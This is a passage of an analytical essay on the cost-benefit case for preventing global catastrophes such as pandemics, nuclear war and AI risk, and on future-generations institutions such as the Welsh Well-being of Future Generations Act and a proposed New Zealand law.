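| Value at the lowest official figure | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Present value at a 7% discount rate, if the benefit comes after ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
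| Benefit per dollar spent | ÷ $400 billion | About $1.60 |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even without counting anyone born later.

These values are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. Using that reduction, along with the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, they calculate a benefit of $8.05 trillion, over twenty times the cost. Neither total includes foreign lives or the benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes.

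### If the risk or the reduction is ten times smaller

The table below shows the programme's benefit for different reductions in risk. It has to exceed $400 billion.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
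| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

If the programme is ten times less effective than the cautious case assumes, it reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points and fails the cost-benefit test on both sets of values. If it is ten times less effective than Shulman and Thornley's best estimate, it reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points and passes only on the less cautious values.

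The calculation does not use the total risk directly, but the total risk limits how much a programme can achieve. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points removes about an eighteenth of a 1.85% risk. If the risk were ten times smaller, a programme that removed the same share would reduce it by only 0.01 points. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity at 9%. These forecasts imply a risk of 0.13% to 1.2% per decade for an event that kills 5 billion people. To reduce that risk by 0.1 points, a programme would have to remove at least a twelfth of it, and perhaps more than three-quarters.

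Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment to defend their assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

They have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which cost about $30 billion a year. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the annual probability of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only one in five to justify their cost. This argument relies on past events, and it covers nearly the whole programme.

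The parts for nuclear weapons and AI lack such a record, but they cost much less. At the cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worth the cost if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The result also depends on the value placed on a life. American analysts often judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. At that threshold, the cautious estimate of the benefit falls to about $206 billion, half the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley answer that the threshold dates from the mid-1990s and that inflation and growth alone would more than double it. At $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, which only just covers the cost.

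### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Longtermists usually give a different reason for preventing catastrophes. They consider extinction an overwhelming loss because everyone who might have lived later never would. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

Suppose 10 trillion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million would then save 100,000 lives on average, worth $700 billion at $7 million each. A government that reasoned this way might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, or keep trained survivors in sealed underground colonies. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley expect that it would lose the support of most citizens, so no democracy could sustain such a policy.

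Shulman and Thornley would still let concern for future people affect the budget through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would pay to uphold a moral commitment even if they gain nothing else from it. American regulators have already counted such sums. When the Justice Department assessed rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

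If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that mainly benefit later generations. This is only about 4% of the main programme's $40 billion a year. The chief example of such a project is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The $5 figure is an illustration and isn't based on a survey, but surveys do suggest that opinion can shift. In one, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that nearly caused it, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. However, people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad may still be unwilling to pay a tax to reduce the risk.

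A longtermist can reply that this budget still leaves out most of what is at stake. A refuge that saved 10,000 people would hardly affect a count of American lives, but humanity might have a future only because of them. Nuclear war is also a much higher priority for someone counting only present lives than for someone counting future ones. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%.

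Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already pay for the best measures, leaving little for a longtermist government to add. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of destroying humanity's prospects if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of such an outbreak lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if an early-warning network has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity's prospects, the same research lowers the overall risk by only a quarter of a point.

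Returns probably diminish in this way, though nobody has measured how fast. But for someone who counts trillions of future lives, even a quarter of a point is worth more than almost any programme would cost. The answer shows what longtermists could gain from a compromise, but it does not refute their moral claim. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept the compromise in private as well as in public, because citizens who suspect a hidden agenda may reject the whole programme.

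### Do such calculations move politicians?

Shulman and Thornley think their policy is achievable because the American government already uses cost-benefit analysis. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that neglected them. But most of the $400 billion would be public spending, which Congress has to approve, and Congress can ignore a favourable analysis.

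The White House requested $88.2 billion over five years for biological defences in its 2023 budget. But Shulman and Thornley report that the PREVENT Pandemics Act contained only about $2 billion in new spending, and that another $2.7 billion was dropped from a larger bill before it became law. They concede that politicians have little incentive to campaign for prevention, since few voters know about the risks. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness, which supports this concern.

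Calculations can influence policy when an institution is set up to use them. Eijgenraam's estimates did so in the Netherlands, which already had a legal safety standard and a fund for dikes. Shulman and Thornley suggest writing their own test into law or executive orders. That would help most if the law also required Congress or the White House to respond publicly whenever a measure passed the test.

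### When several catastrophes are each worth averting

Analysts normally weigh the costs and benefits of each project separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this can fail when projects are large enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption later unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Each is worth averting on its own, because society would give up as much as 40% to do so. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as −(1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂), where *c*₁ is consumption now and *c*₂ is consumption later, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

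| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is best. Paying to avert the first leaves people with less to spend, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second, but averting it costs 35%.

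For catastrophes that strike at random, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert a catastrophe, and *τ* the share it would actually have to give up. With *η* as in the Ramsey rule, and greater than 1, the benefit and cost in terms of welfare are

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

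(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

When a government averts several catastrophes, the benefits add up but the costs multiply. Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit *B* of 1 and a cost *K* of 0.5, and two others each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting just the second and third scores 1.41. The best plan therefore leaves out the catastrophe that a government would choose if it could avert only one. A government that started with the worst danger and worked down its list would miss this plan.

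Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. When *η* is 2, society should avert a severe virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. When *η* is 4, it should avert the virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. These lists only illustrate the rule, because Martin and Pindyck had plenty of data for floods, storms and earthquakes but mostly subjective estimates for the other dangers.

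The problem hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.13% of American national income a year. It would matter if governments funded many such programmes at once. If averting each catastrophe were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, a society facing a large number of them should avert only 17 if *η* is 2, and six if *η* is 4.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, who proposed discount rates that fall with time, also argued that extreme risks can make cost-benefit analysis unworkable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he starts from the fact that nobody has observed enough extreme events to know how likely the worst ones are. This uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

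In a series of disasters, each might leave people with a tenth of the consumption that the one before would have left. If *η* is 3, each disaster is then about 100 times as bad for welfare as the last. If each is also 200 times less likely than the last, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. But if each is only 50 times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Society should then apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. This result became known as the dismal theorem.

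Weitzman applied the idea to global warming. From the studies available in 2007, he guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought ignoring such outcomes was worse. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on the loss, comparable to a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The recommended spending depends heavily on that limit, which can't be inferred from what people pay for safety products such as smoke alarms.

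William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *c*ᵏ, the expected loss is finite whenever *k* is greater than *η* − 2. The theorem also assumes that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus considers it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

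He adds that a policy matters only if it changes the outcome. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their share of the expected loss would be no reason to spend more on defences. He also examines historical collapses in consumption and finds that the tail of their distribution is not fat enough to produce the theorem's result.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. Even if the loss has a limit, the limit may be enormous, and Nordhaus's own models lead to very different policies when the assumed damage from high temperatures changes.

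Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result comes from the chosen formula, and Weitzman is right that a finite answer can still depend mostly on guesses about the worst cases. Shulman and Thornley's calculation cannot produce an infinite answer because it counts at most 330 million deaths at a fixed value each. This limit makes the calculation usable but excludes the loss of civilisation, which worries Weitzman and longtermists most.

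### Jones's estimate for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the danger with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people and led the United States to give up about 4% of a year's national income. He then models a one-time risk of extinction that people can reduce by spending beforehand.

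| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without extra spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that any spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's national income would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the model's baseline, which gives no weight to future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different parameter values, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% also reduces the best amount to zero. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline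 figure to 29.5%.

The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's assumptions. National income is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the model, this spending reduces the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, a quarter of the cost. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If so, the baseline should be to spend nothing, since even the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit. The simulations use the same model, so their 8.1% figure only weakly supports spending on that scale.

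Spending on AI safety could still be an excellent investment, because Jones's baseline assumes that spending reduces the risk very little. On that assumption, $400 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their programme. According to Gilson (2026), Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of national income, or more than $310 billion a year. At $10 million per life, a year of such spending is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 1 in 10,000, but the model cannot show whether it would.

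Growiec and Prettner reach a larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even if the risk from AI is low, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But this is the most that complete safety would be worth, and nobody knows whether money could buy it. Martin and Pindyck's rule would also apply to spending this large, so a government would have to consider pandemics and nuclear war before deciding on it.

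### Which inputs rest on evidence

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Wages and surveys, but only for small risks to individuals |
| Cost of the pandemic measures | Budget requests and a published design for the waste-water network |
| Cost of the nuclear and AI measures | Shulman and Thornley's rough upper limits |
| Chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 | About one per century in the historical record |
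| Chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion | Judgement, informed by near misses and trends |
| Reduction in risk that spending would achieve | Judgement |
| Discount rate and *η* | Partly market evidence, partly an ethical choice |
| Altruistic willingness to pay | An illustrative $5 |

The reduction in risk deserves the most attention because it is the least certain of the inputs that directly multiply the benefit. The highest official value of a life is about 2.4 times the lowest, and moving from a 7% to a 3% discount rate over ten years changes the result by a factor of about 1.5. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's two figures for the reduction differ by a factor of five, and Jones's baseline is less than a twentieth of the smaller one.

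Governments can test some of these measures before they commit the full $400 billion. They could set up a waste-water monitoring network in a few cities, measure how early it detects ordinary influenza and how much it costs, and then decide whether to expand it. AI safety research is harder to test this way, because a method that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones. But the research is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

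## Commissioners and laws for future generations

Shulman and Thornley's argument for prevention does not require anyone to speak for people not yet born. Wales employs a Future Generations Commissioner, Derek Walker, to do that. Under a law that the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, passed in 2015, he advises public bodies on how their decisions will affect later generations. The law has changed how officials plan and talk, but there is little sign that it has led them to spend more on preventing rare catastrophes.

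### What the Welsh Act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for the country. Wales should be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. Each public body must publish its own objectives, take all reasonable steps to meet them and report on its progress. It must also follow five "ways of working": balancing short-term needs against long-term ones, preventing problems, involving the public, working with other bodies, and considering how one objective affects the others. The duties apply to 55 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

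Ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each Senedd election. The commissioner publishes a report a year before each election, partly so that parties can draw on it in their manifestos.

No one can sue a public body for missing the goals. The minister then responsible called this an "intentional policy choice" in evidence for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act's first ten years. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar, told the review that a court could still check whether a body had considered the five ways of working. But that would test how the body reached its decision, not whether the decision was good for later generations. Campaigners have tried unsuccessfully to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

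### A promoter with 27 staff

Walker can give advice, do research and monitor public bodies' objectives. His strongest power is to conduct a formal investigation under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must take part, supply evidence and respond to his recommendations, but they don't have to follow them. Walker's office distinguishes three types of Welsh commissioner. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, protects the rights of a particular group. Walker is a "promoter", which he calls the weakest type.

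The Welsh government gave the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales £1.68 million in 2024–25, about £213,000 less than it had requested, according to the office's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). The office had 27 staff at the end of that year. The Welsh public sector spends almost £30 billion a year, so the office receives about £1 for every £18,000 of spending it tries to influence.

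Ministers set this budget, although the commissioner is supposed to criticise them when necessary. Under new accounting rules, the office could also no longer keep the reserves it had used to pay for section 20 reviews. The Senedd committee called this "unacceptable". It recommended that the Senedd itself appoint and fund the commissioner, and that the government consider letting the commissioner challenge decisions in court.

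### The M4 relief road

The best-known dispute under the Act concerned the Welsh government's plan to relieve congestion on the M4 motorway near Newport by building a 14-mile road across the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife sites. The government argued that the scheme was consistent with the Act, but Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, told the public inquiry in 2017 that the Act did not allow ministers to trade harm to the environment for benefits to the economy.

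The inquiry's inspector recommended building the road, but in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused. He said that Wales could not afford the scheme, which would have cost about £1.6 billion, and that he gave the damage to the Levels more weight than the inspector had. He then set up a commission to find other ways of reducing congestion, and it recommended new railway stations and better bus services.

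Howe could not veto the road, and Drakeford could have rejected it without the Act. Her objection may have made his refusal easier to defend, but nobody can measure how much it mattered. Howe and others told the Senedd committee that it is hard to trace any decision to the Act. The government and the commissioner also applied the same seven goals to the same road and reached opposite conclusions, which shows how much the Act leaves open to interpretation.

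### A review of energy policy

Before 2026 only Howe had used the section 20 power, once to examine how public bodies buy goods and services and once to examine the Welsh government. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether such reviews had changed anything. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act.

Walker announced his first review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), in July 2026. It examines how ministers and public bodies plan energy projects, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). Walker wants Wales to move faster to renewable energy and to give communities a larger share of the benefits. His office asked for evidence in July and August and planned to set the scope of the formal review in October.

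The review is too recent to have produced results. When it does, ministers will have to respond to Walker's recommendations, but they will not have to build a wind farm or change a budget.

### Has the Act changed what Wales spends?

In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing longer-term planning, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. He found that it was not producing the "system-wide change" its designers had intended, and that the health system in particular had some way to go. He has not assessed whether the Act is good value for money, and told the committee that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. The previous government worked out how an independent evaluation might be done, but left the decision to its successor.

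The commissioner's office mostly measures its own activity and what public bodies have promised to do. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh government, reports that public bodies have adopted 22% of the recommendations in Walker's 2025 report and accepted another 30%. The office's counts of advice are harder to interpret. In February 2026 Walker told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) that his office had given 825 pieces of advice and support in nine months. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Year of Impact, Powering Change* reports 492 occasions for the whole year. The two figures presumably count different things, and neither shows whether anyone followed the advice.

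Walker told the committee that prevention had not had as much impact over ten years as his office wanted. He has started working with finance directors to identify which parts of their budgets prevent problems and which pay for the consequences. Thirty-two public bodies have promised to do this. By February one council was planning targets for each of its departments, but the work had not yet affected any budget.

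Walker had also asked the government to ring-fence money for prevention. The government refused, arguing that public bodies should control their own budgets and that prevention ought to influence every decision, so it could not easily be separated from other spending. The committee was right to reject the second argument, because if prevention is only a duty that applies to all spending, nobody has a particular sum to defend when money is short.

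In Wales, "prevention" usually means preventing illness and poverty. The work most relevant to rare catastrophes is on climate and food. All the local boards that coordinate public services now assess climate risks, up from half before Walker's report. Fifteen councils accept that they need a plan for food resilience. The main purpose of these plans is access to healthy local food, but a good one might also help if a volcanic eruption ruined harvests abroad.

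There is no good evidence that the Act has moved money towards defences against pandemics, solar storms or eruptions. It had been in force for almost four years when COVID-19 arrived, and Wales still had a risk register that gave false assurance about its readiness. Much of the responsibility for such dangers lies with the government in London, but Wales runs its own health service, and the Act did not prompt anyone to check whether that service could cope with a pandemic.

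### Why some bodies last

Other countries have given their spokesmen more power, and some of those spokesmen did not last long.

| Body | What it could do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information and ask for time to give an opinion on a bill, which could delay it | Parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigate complaints, intervene in court cases and call for a halt to harm to the environment | In 2012 the post became that of a deputy to a general ombudsman |
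| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term questions and reply to the government's report on the future | It began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000 |
| Wales's commissioner | Investigate public bodies and require a response | The post has existed since 2016 |

The table suggests that powerful bodies attract political opposition. Two academics told the Senedd committee that Israel's commissioner lost his post because of his power to delay legislation. John and MacAskill conclude similarly from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similar powers are at present too partisan to survive an election.

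Hungary is weaker evidence than Israel. Its new constitution also abolished the separate ombudsmen for data protection and minorities, so the government may simply have wanted fewer independent critics.

Institutions with little power can also be abolished. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only write reports for Congress, and it produced about 750 of them between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff found its work useful or very useful. One analysis found that its studies of synthetic fuels had helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed it anyway after a new majority looked for budget cuts.

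Unlike the American office, Finland's committee is made up of politicians from government and opposition parties, so closing it would take a platform away from every large party. It also causes ministers little trouble, because it doesn't normally handle bills and cannot hold them up. Israel's commissioner was an outsider who could slow legislators' work, and few of them had a personal reason to keep him.

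Cross-party support therefore seems to matter at least as much as modest powers, although five bodies are too few to separate their effects. Wales is about to provide another test. Labour passed the Act and led every Welsh government until the election of May 2026. Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised to review the Act and make its effects "measurable", and the new government has inherited that promise. All the parties on the Senedd committee supported a review, which could strengthen the commissioner or give ministers a chance to weaken him.

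Survival is also a low standard for judging these institutions. Finland's committee has lasted for more than thirty years, but power companies pay for the country's nuclear waste repository because a law requires them to. Like the committee, the Dutch Delta Commissioner can only advise, but a ring-fenced fund can pay for what he recommends.

### John and MacAskill's reforms

John and MacAskill would start with reforms too modest to provoke a backlash, then work towards stronger ones over decades or centuries.

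John and MacAskill first propose research institutes inside government that report regularly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations, rather than politicians, could choose the researchers, and the institutes would set their own agendas. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures already does some of this work, and they report that it has made the civil service more willing to consider unlikely but very damaging events. But British ministers had good information about their pandemic plans after Exercise Cygnus and still failed to act on it. John and MacAskill would therefore require the legislature to read the institutes' reports and reply. That would help, though a legislature could still reply without acting.

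John and MacAskill also propose permanent citizens' assemblies with a duty to represent future generations. Each would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen members, who would serve for about two years and be paid about as much as a member of parliament. The assemblies could call experts and choose their own subjects, but their advice would not be binding. Members would have no voters or donors to please, and John and MacAskill expect the assemblies' conclusions to carry nearly as much authority as a consensus of the whole population.

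That expectation is doubtful. After two years of expert briefings, the members would still resemble the public in age and income but might no longer share its opinions. People who had not heard the briefings could reasonably ask why they should defer to them. Ireland's assembly had the most influence on abortion, where its recommendation led to a referendum and voters themselves decided.

A posterity impact statement would work like the environmental assessments that many countries require. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a forecast of those effects and a plan to reduce any harm. John and MacAskill want the forecast to have no time limit and to give the welfare of future people the same weight as that of people alive now. Lord Bird's bill in the British parliament would have required public bodies to look at least 25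 years ahead, but it did not become law.

The penalty for proposing a harmful law might be embarrassment or money. In the stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. If a law had a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage, the premium would be about £10 million. But experts and superforecasters disagreed sevenfold about the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, so the premium for a law on that subject would depend mainly on who wrote the statement. The gentler version can become a formality, as has already happened in Wales, where the campaign group Climate Cymru told the Senedd committee that the Welsh Act often leads to "tick-box exercises".

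The boldest proposal is a second chamber of parliament that works only for future generations. Most members would be citizens chosen at random, the rest would be experts, and no bill could become law without the chamber's consent. An independent research institute would help it set measurable long-term targets. Members' pensions would depend on how well the country met those targets decades later, or on the judgement of whoever sat in the chamber by then. In the second case, members would know that a later chamber would judge how fairly they had treated their predecessors.

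This chamber could block laws that a majority wanted, yet voters could not remove its members. The pensions would also do little to reward members for preventing rare events, which will probably not happen within thirty years whether or not the members prepare for them. The targets would therefore have to measure preparations, such as stocks of food or working monitoring equipment, rather than outcomes. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a political culture more focused on the long term than any country has today.

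### Giving younger voters more weight

In a 2019 essay, MacAskill proposed changing elections instead. Under his illustrative scheme, the votes of people aged 18 to 27 would have a weight of six, and the weight would fall by one every ten years until it reached one at age 68. If the six age groups were equally large, voters under 48 would have 71% of the voting power instead of half. Everyone who lived a full life would pass through every stage, so the system would treat people equally over their lifetimes, though not at any given time.

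Most people understand political equality as an equal vote today. The transition would also be unfair, since someone who was 68 when the system began would have the lowest voting weight for the rest of their life without ever having had the highest. Phasing in the change by year of birth would fix this but would take half a century.

It is also uncertain how much younger voters would help people in the distant future. If VEI 7 eruptions happen on average once every thousand years, someone with 60 years left to live has about a 6% chance of seeing one, compared with 1.5% for someone with 15 years left. Young voters therefore have more reason to prepare for eruptions. But no one voting today will be alive if a waste canister leaks in 5,000 years, so giving young people's votes more weight would help with such problems only if they cared more about strangers than older voters do.

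### Speaking as a resident of 2060

In Future Design, a method developed by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues, some participants in a discussion speak for future generations, but nobody gets extra votes. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, groups of three chose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for the groups that followed. The option that was better for later groups was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member had the task of speaking for later groups.

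The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real plans. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The first group tended to focus on present needs and complaints, and the second proposed more ambitious changes. Residents' workshops also supported raising water charges by about 6% to replace old pipes. However, the residents had also learned how badly the pipes were ageing, and this may have influenced them more than imagining themselves in the future did.

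The effect does not appear everywhere. In a field experiment in Bangladesh, a spokesman for later generations made little difference to city dwellers' choices. Participants may also guess what the organisers hope to hear. Nobody has yet followed a large number of towns to see whether they keep paying.

The method also works less well for rare catastrophes, because someone who imagines an ordinary life in 2060 will think of worn-out pipes, which are certain to be there, long before a ruined harvest. Organisers could correct for this by asking some participants to imagine that the catastrophe has happened and say what they wish the town had done. This would combine Future Design with the scenarios that planners already use.

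### Who can speak for people not yet born?

A more basic objection, which applies however well the institution works, is that people not yet born cannot choose or remove whoever speaks for them, as voters can with a member of parliament. Nor can they correct a commissioner who misunderstands them, so the commissioner may present personal opinions as the wishes of later generations. In the M4 dispute, for example, somebody could have argued just as sincerely that later generations would want the road.

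Defenders can answer that the law already lets adults speak for people who can't speak for themselves. A court may appoint a guardian for a baby, even though the baby has not authorised anyone. The guardian must act in the baby's interests, and the court can replace a bad one. Likewise, a parliament can create a commissioner, define the job and dismiss someone who does it badly. The commissioner's authority then comes from living voters, who are entitled to ask for this kind of advice.

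That reply justifies a right to be heard better than it justifies a veto, because voters who authorise the commissioner can also overrule him. Supporters of a veto need the stronger argument that present decisions can irreversibly harm later people without their consent, much as a majority can harm a minority, and that constitutions already limit majorities for this reason. The comparison is reasonable for a few extreme cases. But future people, unlike a minority, cannot say when they have suffered an injustice, so a chamber representing them would have to decide this by itself.

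The objection is also weaker when the spokesman keeps to interests that later people are almost certain to have. People in 2200 will want to be alive, with enough food and clean water, though nobody knows whether they will want motorways or speak Welsh. Such a spokesman therefore has the best claim to speak for them on preventing catastrophes. Walker's office spends much of its time on subjects such as fair pay, culture and river pollution. These may be good causes, but they concern people alive now, who can already vote on them.

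### The United Nations and New Zealand

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and promised to take account of future people's needs and interests. The Welsh commissioner's office helped to shape the Declaration and says Wales directly inspired it. The Declaration is not legally binding and provides no money. Governments agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

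The Declaration has had few visible effects so far. In December 2024 the European Union appointed its first commissioner responsible for fairness between generations, but the head of the European Commission had promised the post in July, two months before the Declaration.

The most active campaign for a new law is in New Zealand. The small Opportunity Party proposed a Future Generations Act before the 2026 election, and preliminary results suggested the party would enter parliament for the first time. On 16 November, while the parties were discussing a coalition, 16 former politicians and heads of public agencies urged the next government to pass the law, according to News Wire's *Former MPs urge NZ to pass a Future Generations Act* (2026). They included former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer and former members of parliament from National, Labour and the Greens.

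The proposal borrows from Wales but corrects one of the Welsh system's main weaknesses by funding the commissioner in the same way as New Zealand's Auditor-General, without depending on a minister. Governments would have to publish the long-term costs, benefits and risks of budgets and major policies, including the cost of doing nothing. The commissioner would also run citizens' assemblies to help set national goals. The party's leader, Qiulae Wong, estimated that the office would cost about $5 million a year.

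In a poll that the campaigners commissioned, 82% of New Zealanders supported a law requiring governments to consider long-term effects. The leaders of the two largest parties were less enthusiastic. National's Christopher Luxon said the idea sounded like "more waffle". Labour's Chris Hipkins was willing to discuss it but doubted that any law could turn such commitments into more than talk. The duty to publish the cost of doing nothing would partly address his doubt, because voters and journalists could compare that cost with what the government spent. But the plan reserves no money for prevention, so a government could publish a high estimate and still leave prevention to its successors.
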